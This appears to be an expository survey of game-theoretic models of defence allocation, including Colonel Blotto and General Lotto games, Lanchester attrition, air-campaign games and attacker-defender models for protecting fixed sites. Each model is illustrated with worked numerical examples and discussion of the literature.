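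Ranking outcomes is easier than measuring them. Many studies of particular crises use only the order of the payoffs, and some modellers grade them as high, medium or low. A ranking can be enough to find an equilibrium in which each player makes a fixed choice, but it cannot determine the probabilities in a mixed strategy. In the two-target game, the ranking is the same whether the larger installation is worth 3 or 9, but the defender should guard it three times in four if it is worth 3 and nine times in ten if it is worth 9. Scoring high, medium and low as 3, 2 and 1 also assumes that the gap between high and medium equals the gap between medium and low.

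### Deriving the worth of weapons

Analysts also want numerical values for weapons so that they can compare arsenals, score wargames or propose trades in arms control talks. A common method is to score each weapon on its design and add up the scores. The sum is wrong when weapons depend on each other or do the same job.

O'Neill tried a method from cooperative game theory in 1988, treating the weapons as players that form coalitions. The Shapley value of a player is its average contribution over all the orders in which the players could join. For n players, with v(S) as the worth of a coalition S, the value of player i is

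φᵢ = sum over all coalitions S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where |S| is the number of players in S.

Suppose a missile battery alone can protect one site, a radar alone can protect none, and together they can protect four. The radar adds nothing if it joins first and three sites if it joins second, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is 1.5. The battery adds one site if it joins first and four if it joins second, so its value is 2.5. The two values add up to the four sites protected, whereas scoring each item alone would give a total of one.

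The method does not handle the enemy's weapons well, because they reduce the worth of any coalition they join. O'Neill concludes that game models of weapons' worth clarify the informal debate but do not lead to a usable measure. The modeller still has to supply a payoff v(S), the military worth of S, for every combination of weapons S.

### How much a wrong payoff costs

Ho and colleagues conclude that quantifying the payoffs is the main difficulty in modelling a defence problem as a game, and that identifying the players and their strategies is easier. They think accumulated errors may have changed the outcomes of some games and made the models ineffective. They base this judgement on reading the papers and did not solve any of the games again with different payoffs.

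Such a test is simple for the two-target game. If the larger installation is worth a and the lesser is worth 1, the defender makes the attacker indifferent by setting a(1 − p) = p, so it guards the larger one with probability p = a/(a + 1). Suppose the true value of a is 3 but the defender calculates p from a different value. The table shows the defender's expected loss against an attacker who knows both the true value and p.

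| Defender's figure for the larger target | Probability of guarding it | Attacker's best target | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | Larger | 1.50 |
| 2 | 2/3 | Larger | 1.00 |
| 3 (correct) | 3/4 | Either | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4/5 | Lesser | 0.80 |
| 6 | 6/7 | Lesser | 0.86 |

A defender who thinks the larger target is worth 2 expects to lose 2/3 but loses 1, a third more than necessary. Overestimating the value by the same amount adds only 0.05 to the loss. Underestimating is worse because it exposes the larger target, whereas the target exposed by an overestimate is worth only 1, so the loss can never exceed 1.

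The harm from the defender's mistake also depends on what the attacker knows. If the attacker, too, mistakenly values the larger target at 2 and plays the equilibrium odds for that value, it strikes that target one time in three. The defender's true expected loss is then 7/9, or about 0.78, close to the best possible.

This only partly supports Ho and colleagues. A payoff error of one-third can do a lot of harm or almost none, depending on its direction and on the attacker. The choice of players can matter just as much, since a second attacker raised the loss from 0.75 to 1 even though every payoff was correct.

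### Defences that allow for doubtful payoffs

A defender who cannot settle on one value for a target can use a range. If the larger target is worth between 2 and 4, guarding it with probability 4/5 keeps the expected loss to 0.8 for every value in the range. No other probability guarantees a lower maximum loss, but this guarantee depends only on the highest value. The defender could instead minimize the largest gap between its expected loss and the lowest it could have achieved had it known the true value. Guarding the larger target about 77 per cent of the time does this and keeps the gap to at most about 0.11. Ho and colleagues also mention games with fuzzy payoffs, which replace an exact number with a graded range such as "about 3".

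Robust models apply the same idea to other unknowns. Bracken and colleagues found missile-defence allocations that stay within a certain percentage of the best result for any size of attack. Keith and colleagues modelled combined air and cyber attacks, using strategies between the equilibrium and the best reply to the opponent's expected behaviour. In their tests, the equilibrium was the safest choice but did not give the highest payoff.

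Adversarial risk analysis forecasts the opponent's actions instead of solving for an equilibrium. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) describes how the analyst takes one side, puts probabilities on the opponent's payoffs, beliefs and way of reasoning, and solves the opponent's problem many times with values drawn from those probabilities. The share of runs in which the opponent picks an action becomes the probability of that action. The analyst then chooses the action that is best on average for their own side. Unlike standard games of incomplete information, the method does not require both sides to start with the same beliefs and know that they do.

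The two-target game shows the possible gains and risks of acting on a forecast of the attacker's choice. Suppose the defender thinks the attacker is equally likely to value the larger target at 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and that the attacker expects it to be guarded 70 per cent of the time. An attacker who values the larger target at 3 or more will strike it, so the probability of a strike there is 3/5. The defender should therefore always guard it, for an expected loss of 0.4. If the attacker instead expects it to be guarded 82 per cent of the time, only one who values it at 5 will strike it. The probability falls to 1/5, and the defender should always guard the lesser target, for an expected loss of 0.6. Both losses are lower than the equilibrium loss of 0.75, but if the forecast is wrong, the defender could lose 1 in the first case and 3 in the second.

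The recommendation changed because of a belief about what the attacker believes, which is very hard to check. Banks and colleagues consider the probabilities of the opponent's actions the hardest quantity to obtain. An analyst can model an opponent who models the defender, and so on, but Banks and colleagues cite evidence that people rarely reason beyond the second level except in highly structured games such as chess. They criticise game theory because its solutions are often sensitive to uncertain judgements about the adversary, but they do not consider any of their objections decisive. They also accept that every version of their own method takes significant effort.

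Adversarial risk analysis still needs payoffs for the enemy. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) applies the method to an organisation that chooses a defence, faces an attack by a malicious employee and then chooses how to recover. The defender has to supply the attacker's payoffs as random quantities. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) points out that the analyst must also assume a mathematical form for these payoffs. The analyst can give a range for the larger target's value to the attacker instead of claiming that it is exactly 3, but a range that leaves out the true value can mislead the defender, as a wrong number can.

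## Dividing forces among battlefields and over time

A commander with many battalions can divide them, unlike the guard in the two-target game, who could stand at only one installation. The enemy can divide its forces too. The standard model of this decision is the Colonel Blotto game, in which two sides simultaneously split fixed forces among several battlefields, and whichever side sends the larger force to a battlefield wins it.

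Suppose Blue has a force of size B, Red has one of size R, and there are n battlefields. Blue chooses amounts b₁, …, bₙ, none of them negative, that add up to at most B. Red chooses r₁, …, rₙ in the same way without seeing Blue's choice. If battlefield i is worth vᵢ to both sides, Blue's payoff is

sum over all i of vᵢ × wᵢ, where wᵢ = 1 if bᵢ > rᵢ and wᵢ = 0 if bᵢ < rᵢ.

The modeller has to add a rule for ties. Red wins whatever Blue does not, so the payoffs always add up to the same total and the modeller can treat the game as zero-sum.

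Dividing forces the same way every time is usually a mistake. Suppose each side has nine battalions for three equally valuable battlefields. If Red learns that Blue always sends three to each, Red can send five, four and none, and win two of the three. Whatever fixed split Blue chooses, Red can give up one battlefield and use the troops it saves to outnumber Blue on the other two.

There are exceptions. With n battlefields, a side with n times the enemy's force can match the enemy's whole force on every battlefield, and if it wins ties it cannot lose anywhere. If the forces are equal but one battlefield is worth more than all the others together, each side should send everything there.

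### Two units and two sites

In the smallest interesting case, each side has two indivisible units to split 2–0, 1–1 or 0–2 between two sites. Suppose that the defender succeeds only if it holds both sites, and that it holds a site when the forces there are equal. *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game* (Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn, 2026) uses this payoff for systems that a single breach can compromise. The table gives 1 when the defender succeeds.

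| | Attacker 2–0 | Attacker 1–1 | Attacker 0–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender 2–0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Defender 1–1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Defender 0–2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Because the totals are equal, any split other than the attacker's leaves the defender short at one site. If the defender plays each split with probability 1/3, it succeeds one time in three whatever the attacker does. If the attacker does the same, the defender cannot do better, so the value of the game is 1/3.

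This value depends on how the model scores the sites, how it treats ties and how large the units are. If each site counts separately, the same odds are still best for both sides, but the defender keeps an average of 4/3 sites out of two. If, in addition, a tie gives the site to neither side, every pair of splits is a draw. With ten units a side, there are 11 possible splits, and a defender who must hold both sites succeeds one time in 11. As the units get smaller, the defender's chance falls towards zero.

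An analyst who counts forces in brigades can get a different answer from one who counts in companies, and using smaller units does not always fix this. *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games* (Bichler, 2026) constructs a two-battlefield game in which, however small the units are, one side can gain 1/12 of the total value by using an amount that is not a whole number of units.

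### From Borel to Roberson

Émile Borel posed the game in 1921. Each player divides one unit among three positions and wins by placing more than the other player at two of them. Borel and Jean Ville published a solution in 1938.

*A Continuous Colonel Blotto Game* (Gross and Wagner, 1950), a RAND memorandum about a colonel attacking hills, solves every case with two hills. Suppose the hills are equally valuable, Blue has a force of 3 and Red has 2. Red's best plan is to choose among 0–2, 1–1 and 2–0 with equal probability. Blue can send 0.5, 1.5 or 2.5 to the first hill, again with equal probability, and the rest to the second. Blue then takes both hills one time in three and each side takes one otherwise, so Red, with two-fifths of the troops, wins a third of the value on average.

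Gross and Wagner found a geometric method for dividing a force among three hills when both sides have equal forces. Blue draws a triangle with sides proportional to the hills' values, inscribes a circle in it and erects a hemisphere on the circle. Blue then picks a random point on the hemisphere's surface and projects it straight down into the triangle. Lines from the projected point to the corners divide the triangle into three smaller ones, whose areas give the share of the force for each hill.

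The method works because the force Blue sends to each hill is equally likely to be any size from zero to a maximum proportional to the hill's value. For hills worth 3, 4 and 5, the maximums are a half, two-thirds and five-sixths of Blue's force. Up to those maximums, each soldier Red sends adds the same expected value on any hill, so Red gains nothing by favouring one hill over another.

Gross and Wagner found many other solutions, some built from ever smaller hexagons. In all of them, the amount on each hill follows the same distribution. They suspected that this was true of every solution but could not prove it.

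The game was much harder to solve for unequal forces on three or more battlefields. Roberson's dissertation, *The Colonel Blotto game*, separates the question of how much each side sends to each battlefield considered alone from the question of how to combine those amounts so that they fit the budget every time. Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, call Roberson's 2006 article on battlefields of equal value the breakthrough that revived the field, but say that a general solution for unequal forces and arbitrary values is still missing. Experimenters have since had volunteers play the game. In one variant, the colonel's troops may refuse orders.

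### Budgets that bind only on average

Much of the recent work uses the General Lotto game, which changes one rule. A side may sometimes send more than its budget, provided that its average total stays within it. The modeller can then treat each battlefield separately, and the solution is a short formula:

weaker side's share of the total value = smaller budget / (2 × larger budget).

With budgets of 3 and 2, the weaker side wins 1/3 of the total value and the stronger side wins 2/3. These shares do not depend on the number of battlefields or their individual values.

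Suppose the stronger side has 3 units of force and the weaker side has 2, to divide between two equal battlefields. The stronger side then sends an average of 1.5 units to each, and the weaker side sends an average of 1. On each battlefield, the stronger side picks a random amount between 0 and 3, with all amounts equally likely. The weaker side sends nothing with probability 1/3, and otherwise picks an amount in the same way.

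If the weaker side contested every battlefield, it would be outnumbered on average at each one. If it abandons a third of them, it can send an average of 1.5 to each of the rest, as many as the stronger side sends. It wins half of those contests, which gives it 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 of the value. It has to choose the abandoned battlefields at random, or the stronger side would move its troops away from them.

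The stronger side spreads out because it does not know which battlefields the enemy will contest, and the enemy could take an empty one with a token force. It sends unequal amounts because if a commander with 30 battalions always sent three to each of ten battlefields, an enemy with 20 could send four to each of five and win half the value instead of a third.

The General Lotto game is a better model of forces that a commander can save on one day and use on another than of a single battle. Paarporn and Marden consider it an accurate approximation to Colonel Blotto when there are about ten or more equal battlefields. However, it overstates what a very weak side can win. With ten battlefields and budgets of 10 and 1, the Lotto formula gives the weaker side 5 per cent of the value. In Colonel Blotto, where budgets are fixed, the stronger side can match the enemy's whole force on every battlefield,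 so the weaker side gets nothing if the stronger side wins ties.

The Lotto solution can also help with fixed budgets and indivisible units. *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game* (2025) uses it for unequal forces, provided the players can carry out the Lotto strategies without ever exceeding their budgets. *Beyond Arbitrary Allocations* (2026) studies the case in which one side cannot randomize freely.

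### Contests the smaller force can win

In both games, 101 soldiers always beat 100. A contest success function replaces this rule with a formula that turns the two sides' efforts into each side's probability of winning. Shubik and Weber's *Systems Defense Games* (1978) uses a family of them. If the defender sends x to a site and the attacker sends y, the defender keeps it with probability

γxᵐ / (γxᵐ + (1 − γ)yᵐ).

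Here γ is how easy the site is to defend, from 0 to 1, and m is how much a difference in numbers matters. When γ is 1/2, a defender who outnumbers the attacker by 3 to 2 keeps the site with probability 0.55 if m is 1/2, 0.60 if m is 1 and 0.69 if m is 2. As m grows without limit, the larger force always wins, as in Colonel Blotto.

The choice of m can remove the need to randomize. Each side's best plan is a fixed split in proportion to the battlefields' values when m is 1, γ is 1/2 at every site, and the values add up. Each side can announce its split without loss. With budgets of 3 and 2, the weaker side then wins 2/5 of the value instead of 1/3. It no longer needs to abandon any battlefield, because even a small force has some chance.

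The advice to concentrate at random therefore depends on how strongly numbers determine who wins. Shubik and Weber call the shape of the function an empirical question. They doubt that the larger force usually wins, because statistics on the sizes of winning and losing forces in major battles do not seem to support this.

Another change gives one side a head start on some battlefields. Paarporn and Marden describe a defender who places some resources in advance, where the attacker can see them, and keeps the rest mobile. The larger total still wins each site. The defender should divide the fixed part in proportion to the sites' values. Suppose it has 3 in all, the attacker has 2, and budgets bind on average. Their formula gives these results:

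| Defender's resources | Share of the value it keeps |
|---|---|
| All mobile | 0.67 |
| Half fixed, half mobile | 0.64 |
| All fixed | 0.33 |

Publicly fixing half of the defences barely lowers the defender's result here, but fixing all of them halves it, because the attacker then knows exactly what it needs at each site.

### Linked battlefields and networks

Adding up the values of battlefields is wrong when losing one changes what another is worth. Shubik and Weber assign a worth v(S) to every set S of surviving sites, as in the Shapley value calculation for weapons. In their example of three missile sites, one site alone is worth nothing. Sites 1 and 2 together are worth 1, sites 1 and 3 are worth 2, sites 2 and 3 are worth 3, and all three are worth 4.

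Suppose the forces are equal, γ is 1/2 everywhere and m is small. Each site then survives half the time, and defending it is worth what it adds, on average, to the other survivors. Site 1 adds nothing if neither of the others survives, 1 if only site 2 does, 2 if only site 3 does and 1 if both do, for an average of 1. The averages for sites 2 and 3 are 1.5 and 2, so both sides should split their forces 2/9, 3/9 and 4/9. If the defender can also pay to harden sites, it should start with site 3, though with a large enough budget it spends nearly equal amounts on all three.

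The most extreme link is a system that fails if any one of its n sites falls. With average budgets of X for the defender and Y for the attacker, Paarporn and Marden give the defender's chance of holding out as

X / (2nY) if X < nY, and 1 − nY / (2X) otherwise.

This is the General Lotto formula with the attacker's budget multiplied by n. With ten sites and equal budgets, the defender holds out 5 per cent of the time. For an even chance with ten sites, the defender needs ten times the attacker's budget.

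The attacker's best strategy is to put everything on one site chosen at random, while the defender sends the same randomly drawn amount to every site. The attacker concentrates even when it has more resources than the defender, because it needs to win only one site. The rule that the weaker side concentrates applies to games in which each side's payoff is the sum of the values of the sites it wins.

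Applying the budget limit only on average also matters more in this game. With equal budgets and two sites, the Lotto formula gives the defender a 1/4 chance of staying safe. With fixed forces, that chance was 1/3 when each side had two indivisible units, and it is close to zero when the forces are finely divisible. For equal fixed forces, the formula therefore understates the defender's safety when each side has two indivisible units and overstates it when each has more than three.

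Many networks lie between these extremes. A defender keeps a supply route open by holding every point on at least one path, so the attacker has to cut every path to close it. Paarporn and Marden report that theorists have solved a large family of such games by combining the solutions for simpler ones. Games that a side wins by taking a majority of the battlefields are harder to solve, and exact solutions exist only for games with three battlefields.

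### Several kinds of resource and more than two players

Forces are rarely interchangeable. In Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn's model, the attacker has a separate resource for each type of attack, and each type of defence works better against some attacks than others. The defender fails if any attack gets through. The paper gives the exact solution for two types of attack, and upper and lower bounds for more than two.

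Suppose the attacker's two resources average 1 and 4, and the defender has 9. If all the defences work equally well against both attacks, the model gives the defender a 1/2 chance of success. If 6 of the 9 work only against the weaker attack and the other 3 only against the stronger, the chance falls to 1/3. Specialized defences bought in the best proportions, 3 and 6, would do as well as general ones. Flexible equipment is therefore worth most to a defender who may have misjudged the threat when buying it.

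*Colonel Blotto with Battlefield Games* (2025) adds a second game on each battlefield, which starts from the forces allocated there, so those forces alone do not decide the result. In one version, meant for security problems, only the defender has troops to allocate. This version is easier to solve and has an equilibrium under more conditions.

When there is a third player, a player can gain by giving troops away. *Coalitional Colonel Blotto Games with application to the economics of alliances* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2008) applies the game to allies. Paarporn and Marden describe a version in which two allies fight a common enemy on separate fronts. The enemy first publicly divides its budget between the fronts, and each front is then a General Lotto game.

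Suppose the fronts are equally valuable, and ally A has 1 unit of troops, ally B has 4 and the enemy has 3. The enemy does best by sending 2 units against A and 1 against B, so A keeps 25 per cent of its front's value and B keeps 87.5 per cent. If B publicly gives one unit to A, the enemy sends about 2.45 against A and 0.55 against B. A now keeps 41 per cent and B 91 per cent. B gains, although it cares only about its own front, because the enemy has moved troops away from it. Discarding troops never helps in this model, but surrendering some disputed territory to the enemy sometimes does, because it also leads the enemy to move troops away.

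Equilibria are more complicated in games with three independent sides. *The Complexity of Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Games with Player-Specific Values* (2026) gives an example with three players, three battlefields and budgets of 3, 1 and 1. One equilibrium has irrational probabilities, which no fraction can express exactly, and another has rational ones. With three players, a planner also cannot assume that combining strategies from different equilibria will produce another equilibrium.

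### Dividing aircraft among missions each day

In an air campaign, how each side allocates its aircraft today affects how many both sides have tomorrow. *A Game Theory Analysis of Tactical Air War* (Berkovitz and Dresher, 1959) sets up a game in which both sides divide their aircraft among three tasks at every strike. Counter-air missions destroy enemy aircraft, air defence weakens the enemy's counter-air missions, and ground support adds directly to the payoff. *A Tactical Air Game* (Fulkerson and Johnson, 1957) had already solved a simpler model in which both sides suffer the same rates of loss.

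The value of destroying an aircraft depends on how many days of the campaign remain. Suppose an aircraft can add one unit of ground support a day or destroy a quarter of an enemy aircraft on its airfield, and there is no air defence. With eight days left after the current one, each enemy aircraft destroyed would have flown at least eight support missions, so attacking the airfield is worth at least two units. With two days left, it is worth only half a unit. Both sides should attack airfields until four days remain after the current one, and then switch to ground support.

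A later paper by Berkovitz and Dresher, *Allocation of Two Types of Aircraft in Tactical Air War* (1960), lets bombers choose between counter-air and ground support, and fighters between air defence and ground support. In the last strikes, both sides put everything into ground support. In the early strikes, both have to randomize, because fighters on air defence are useful only if the enemy's bombers come, and the bombers do best when the fighters are elsewhere.

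*On MaxMin and MinMax Strategies in Multi-Stage Games and ATACM* (Anderson, Bracken and colleagues, 1976) criticizes a US model of air campaigns that gave each side the fixed allocation with the best worst case instead of letting it randomize. The model's developers argued that commanders would dislike choosing at random and that a war in Europe would happen at most once. An example in the paper, with invented payoffs to Blue, shows the difficulty.

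| | Red: close air support | Red: airbase attack | Red: interception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue: close air support | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Blue: airbase attack | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Blue: interception | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Blue's cautious choice is to attack airbases, which guarantees a payoff of 2. If it flies close air support with probability 0.4 and attacks airbases with probability 0.6, its expected payoff is at least 3.4. Anderson and colleagues point out that a Red commander who saw Blue attack airbases every day would switch to interception and push the payoff down towards 2.

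They also respond to the objection that the war happens only once. Thirty days with three raids a day in two areas would require 180 allocations, which is more like playing a game many times. They concede that one unlucky raid on the first day could decide the campaign, which would make an average less reassuring.

The cautious method also undervalues flexible aircraft. In another of their examples, a change of forces raises Blue's expected result under the best mixed strategy from 3.4 to more than 200 but lowers its guaranteed minimum from 2 to 1, so a planner who looked only at the minimum would reject the better force.

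Realistic campaigns were hard to solve. O'Neill reports that by 1990 analysts had solved only simplified versions, and that most large computer models of air and ground war did not include an opponent's best reply. A 1973 counterexample showed that TAC CONTENDER, a program designed to find the best allocation, could get it wrong.

### Dividing fire under Lanchester's equations

Air models usually move in daily steps, while models of gunfire run continuously. Most of them start from the attrition equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War. If B and R are the numbers of Blue and Red soldiers still fighting, and β and ρ are the rates at which one soldier on each side hits enemies with aimed fire, then

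dB/dt = −ρR and dR/dt = −βB.

It follows that βB² − ρR² stays constant during the battle, so at a given rate of fire, a force's strength is proportional to the square of its size. With equal rates of fire, 500 Blue soldiers who destroy a Red force of 300 have 400 left. If Red's soldiers arrive in two successive groups of 150, Blue has about 453 left, so splitting its force more than halves the losses Red inflicts. When soldiers fire into an area without aiming, losses also depend on how many targets are in it, and the first equation becomes dB/dt = −ρRB.

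These equations treat each side as uniform. If a side has both infantry and artillery, the modeller must decide what each fires at. O'Neill found that analysts nearly always divided the fire in some arbitrary proportion and kept it fixed throughout the battle, which a cleverer opponent could exploit. In the late 1950s, Herbert Weiss modelled the choice as a differential game in which each side's artillery can fire at the enemy's artillery or infantry, and the infantry fight only each other.

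Let B and R now stand for infantry and G and H for Blue's and Red's guns. Blue aims a fraction u of its artillery fire at infantry and Red aims a fraction w. With equal rates on both sides, the equations are

dR/dt = −aB − cuG, dH/dt = −k(1 − u)G,

dB/dt = −aR − cwH, dG/dt = −k(1 − w)H.

Here a is the rate at which infantry hit infantry, c is the rate at which guns hit infantry, and k is the rate at which guns hit guns. Each side chooses its fraction at every moment.

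The bombardment before an infantry assault is a simple case, with a = 0. Suppose each side wants the largest possible advantage in infantry numbers when the assault begins, T hours from now. A gun firing at infantry removes c soldiers an hour. A gun firing at guns removes k guns an hour, and each of those guns would have removed c soldiers an hour for the remaining T hours, so an hour of firing at guns saves kcT soldiers. Firing at guns is therefore better while kT is greater than 1. If k is 0.1, both sides should fire at guns until ten hours before the assault, and then at infantry.

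This is the same logic as in the air campaign without air defence. Neither side has to randomize, since the best target does not depend on where the enemy's guns are pointing. Later authors made the problem more realistic. In one variant that O'Neill describes, the attacking infantry fire without precise aim as they advance, and the artillery has to stop when the two sides meet. Another combines the choice of targets with resupply.

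### How many real decisions fit

O'Neill found fewer military uses of Colonel Blotto than theorists had expected, and thought this was because opposing sides rarely both send forces to several places in numbers the other did not foresee. The exceptions in O'Neill's survey are Shubik and Weber's defence of networks, a measure of aircraft carrier presence, and some models of missile defence.

Paarporn and Marden argue that the game suits a wide range of security problems. Their examples include a factory operator dividing intrusion sensors among control systems, a coast guard placing vessels against traffickers, and rangers protecting wildlife from poachers. In each case, both sides divide limited resources among several contests, and each side's best division depends on the other's. They say the game has seen limited use in control engineering because the mathematics is difficult, a problem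 the General Lotto game has eased.

O'Neill's objection is strong for land battles. Armies watch each other, hold reserves and reinforce positions under attack, so neither side's allocation of forces is hidden or final. The objection is weaker for computer networks, where a defender may not know which systems an attacker is targeting, and the attacker may not know how closely the defender is monitoring each one.

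But several of Paarporn and Marden's examples break a different assumption of Colonel Blotto, that a side wins by bringing more of the same resource than its opponent. A trafficker only needs to avoid a coast guard vessel, not outnumber it, and the same is true of a poacher avoiding a patrol. A large theoretical literature shows that modellers can write such problems as Blotto games, but comparing the models with what attackers do would give stronger evidence that they fit.

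Missile attack fits the Blotto game better than most of these. Warheads and interceptors can be counted, and in some models neither side can see the other's allocation or reassign a weapon to another site. O'Neill notes that those models are exactly Blotto games when the interceptors never miss.

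## Defending fixed targets against an attacker who sees the defences

Blast walls, missile batteries and most other protection for fixed sites are hard to hide. Modellers therefore use a sequential attacker-defender game, in which the defender divides a budget among the sites and the attacker sees the division before striking one of them. In Colonel Blotto, neither player sees the other's division before choosing their own.

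### Making the defended targets equally attractive

Suppose site i is worth vᵢ to both sides and the defender spends cᵢ on it. An attack there succeeds with probability pᵢ, which falls as cᵢ rises. The attacker strikes the site where the expected damage, vᵢ × pᵢ, is highest, so the defender wants to make that maximum as low as possible.

If an attack on one defended site would do less expected damage than an attack on the most attractive site, the defender can reduce the maximum expected damage by moving a little money from the first site to the second. The defender can keep doing this until expected damage is the same, L, at every defended site. Sites worth less than L are left undefended, because the attacker can already do more damage elsewhere.

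If spending c cuts the chance of a successful attack to e^(−c), each defended site must satisfy vᵢe^(−cᵢ) = L. The rule is then

cᵢ = ln(vᵢ / L) if vᵢ > L, and cᵢ = 0 otherwise,

where L is the number that makes the spending add up to the budget.

For example, a defender has a budget of 2 and two sites worth 10 and 4. If the defender protects both, ln(10/L) + ln(4/L) = 2, which gives L = √40 / e, or about 2.33. The defender spends about 1.46 on the first site and 0.54 on the second. An equal split would leave an expected loss of 10/e, or about 3.68, at the first site, where the attacker would strike. The table adds a third site worth 1 and varies the budget.

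| Budget | Site worth 10 | Site worth 4 | Site worth 1 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 4.07 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 0.54 | 0 | 2.33 |
| 4 | 2.41 | 1.49 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

With a budget of 0.9, the defender spends everything on the first site, which still attracts the attacker slightly more than the undefended second site. The defender starts spending on the second site once the budget passes ln(10/4), about 0.92, and on the third once it passes ln 40, about 3.69.

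The defender loses nothing here by letting the attacker see the split. If the attacker could not see it and struck the first two sites with equal probability, the expected loss would be 5e^(−c₁) + 2e^(−c₂), and no division of a budget of 2 brings that below 2.33. This result requires that the defences can be finely divided and that each extra unit of spending achieves less than the last. In the two-target game, the single guard cannot be divided, and the defender loses 1 if the attacker can see the guard and 3/4 if not.

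*Vulnerability and Defence* (Iqbal, Honhaga and colleagues, 2025) applies the same rule to drones attacking tanks. A ground force shares five protective resources among four tanks, and the drone team sees the probability that each tank is covered before choosing which to attack. The paper calculates these probabilities by making the drone team indifferent among all four tanks, but this method can fail when one tank is worth little. Suppose the team gains 8, 8, 6 and 1 from hitting the respective tanks when they are uncovered, and loses 2 from attacking a covered one. Making the team indifferent among all four would require a negative probability of covering the last tank. The modeller must instead leave that tank uncovered and equalize the team's expected gains from the other three, which gives coverage of about 38, 38 and 23 per cent. The paper also defines a tank's coverage as an average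 over the resources, so the four probabilities always add up to 1, and doubling the number of resources would not increase total coverage.

### When the attacker has its own values

If the two sides value the sites differently, the game is no longer zero-sum. Powell (2009), in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, proves that a defender who knows the attacker's values should still keep the attacker's payoff as low as possible. The attacker then strikes whichever of its equally good targets harms the defender least.

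Suppose the attacker values two sites at 10 and 4, the defender values them at 6 and 8, and the budget is again 2. The defender spends 1.46 and 0.54, as before, with most of the money on the site that it values less. Attacks would succeed with probability 0.23 at the first site and 0.58 at the second, so the defender would expect to lose 1.40 or 4.65. The attacker expects the same gain from either site, but in equilibrium it strikes the first. If it struck the second, the defender would move a tiny sum there and make the first the better target. The defender's expected loss is therefore 1.40. A defender who equalized its own losses across the sites instead would lose 2.55.

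That advantage depends on knowing how much the attacker values each site. If the defender equalizes its own losses, it is sure to lose no more than 2.55, whatever the attacker wants. With the other plan, it could lose 4.65 if the attacker values the second site slightly more than the defender thought.

Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007), in *Choosing What to Protect*, study a defender who has only a probability distribution over the attacker's values for two sites. The attacker sees the defences and strikes site 1 if a₁p₁ is greater than a₂p₂, where a₁ and a₂ are the attacker's values for the sites and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that an attack on each would succeed. For the defender, the probability of an attack on each site depends on the ratio of p₁ to p₂, so extra protection at one site makes an attack on the other more likely.

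A site can therefore be too secure, even if the extra protection is free. Suppose the defender values the sites at 10 and 4 and cannot get p₁ below 0.5. The attacker could value the second site at anything from zero to twice as much as the first, with all ratios equally likely. The defender can choose p₂ at no cost.

| Chance that an attack on the second site succeeds | Probability that the attacker chooses it | Defender's expected loss |
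|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.75 | 4.25 |
| 0.56 | 0.55 | 3.47 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 5.00 |

The best choice is about 0.56. Any further protection of the lesser site sends the attacker to the greater one too often.

Spreading defence money widely takes it from more likely targets and can also deflect attacks towards them. Bier (2005), in the report *Choosing What to Protect*, criticizes a US formula that guaranteed every state 0.75 per cent of federal grants for terrorism preparedness, whatever its risk. A separate programme for the cities at highest risk grew from seven cities to 80 within about a year.

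If each site has its own owner, the owners spend too much in total, because each counts an attack deflected to another site as a gain. Suppose there are two sites worth 10 each, in the same units as spending, and the attacker strikes site 1 with probability p₁/(p₁ + p₂). A single defender who minimizes losses plus spending spends 1.61 on each site, for a total cost of 5.22. Two separate owners spend 2.01 each, for a total cost of 5.36. The sites are safer, but the extra safety is worth less than the owners paid for it. Bier notes that owners have a reason to spend too little when one party's protection also helps others, as when one computer user stops a virus from spreading.

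Large numbers of similar sites are harder to defend. If a defender cannot tell which of N equally valuable sites the attacker prefers, each faces an attack with probability 1/N, while the cost of protecting each stays the same. Under the e^(−c) formula, if each site is worth 10, protecting any of them stops being worthwhile once there are ten. The defender then has to find out which few sites the attacker wants, or make attacking less attractive in general.

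Bier and colleagues model the second approach with an opportunity cost K, which is what the attacker gives up by attacking, including losses from the retaliation it expects. The attacker attacks only if its expected gain exceeds K. A higher K can raise or lower the defender's best level of spending. In the example with sites worth 10 and 4 to both sides, suppose there is no fixed budget and spending is measured in the same units as damage. If K is below about 0.74, deterring every attack costs more than it saves, so the defender spends 2.30 and accepts an expected loss of 2. Just above 0.74, deterrence becomes worthwhile and spending jumps to 4.30. As K rises further, deterrence requires less spending, falling to 0.92 when K is 4 and to zero when K is 10. Countries similarly spend little on defending themselves against their allies.

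Bier and colleagues also find that the defender does better by making its defences public. It could announce the allocation it would choose in equilibrium if its defences were secret, and do no worse. It may also find a better allocation, because announcing its defences lets it influence where the attacker goes. This result assumes finely divisible defences with diminishing returns, and an attacker who already knows what each site is worth. An attacker who does not know the sites' values might infer them from the defences, so a defender may gain by hiding or faking its defences, which a later section covers.

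### Shared defences and attackers who choose their effort

Some measures, such as border security and intelligence, protect every site at once. Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, analyses this case as well as independent sites, threats that are partly natural, such as disease, and uncertainty about which targets the terrorists prefer. Under the equal-attractiveness rule, a defender with ten defended sites has to spread each extra unit of money over all ten, which multiplies the expected loss by e^(−1/10), a cut of about 9.5 per cent. A shared measure is therefore the better purchase if a unit of spending on it cuts an attack's chance of success at every site by more than that. With two defended sites, it would have to cut the chance by more than 39 per cent.

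In the models so far, the attacker chooses where to strike but not how hard. Another paper called *Choosing what to protect* (Hausken, 2014) makes success at a site depend on both sides' efforts and on contest intensity, which is the exponent m in the contest success function. The defender protects two equivalent sites when m is low, but may do best to protect neither when m is high and the attacker has ample resources. With m at 5, for example, a defender who puts in half the attacker's effort at a site keeps it only one time in 33.

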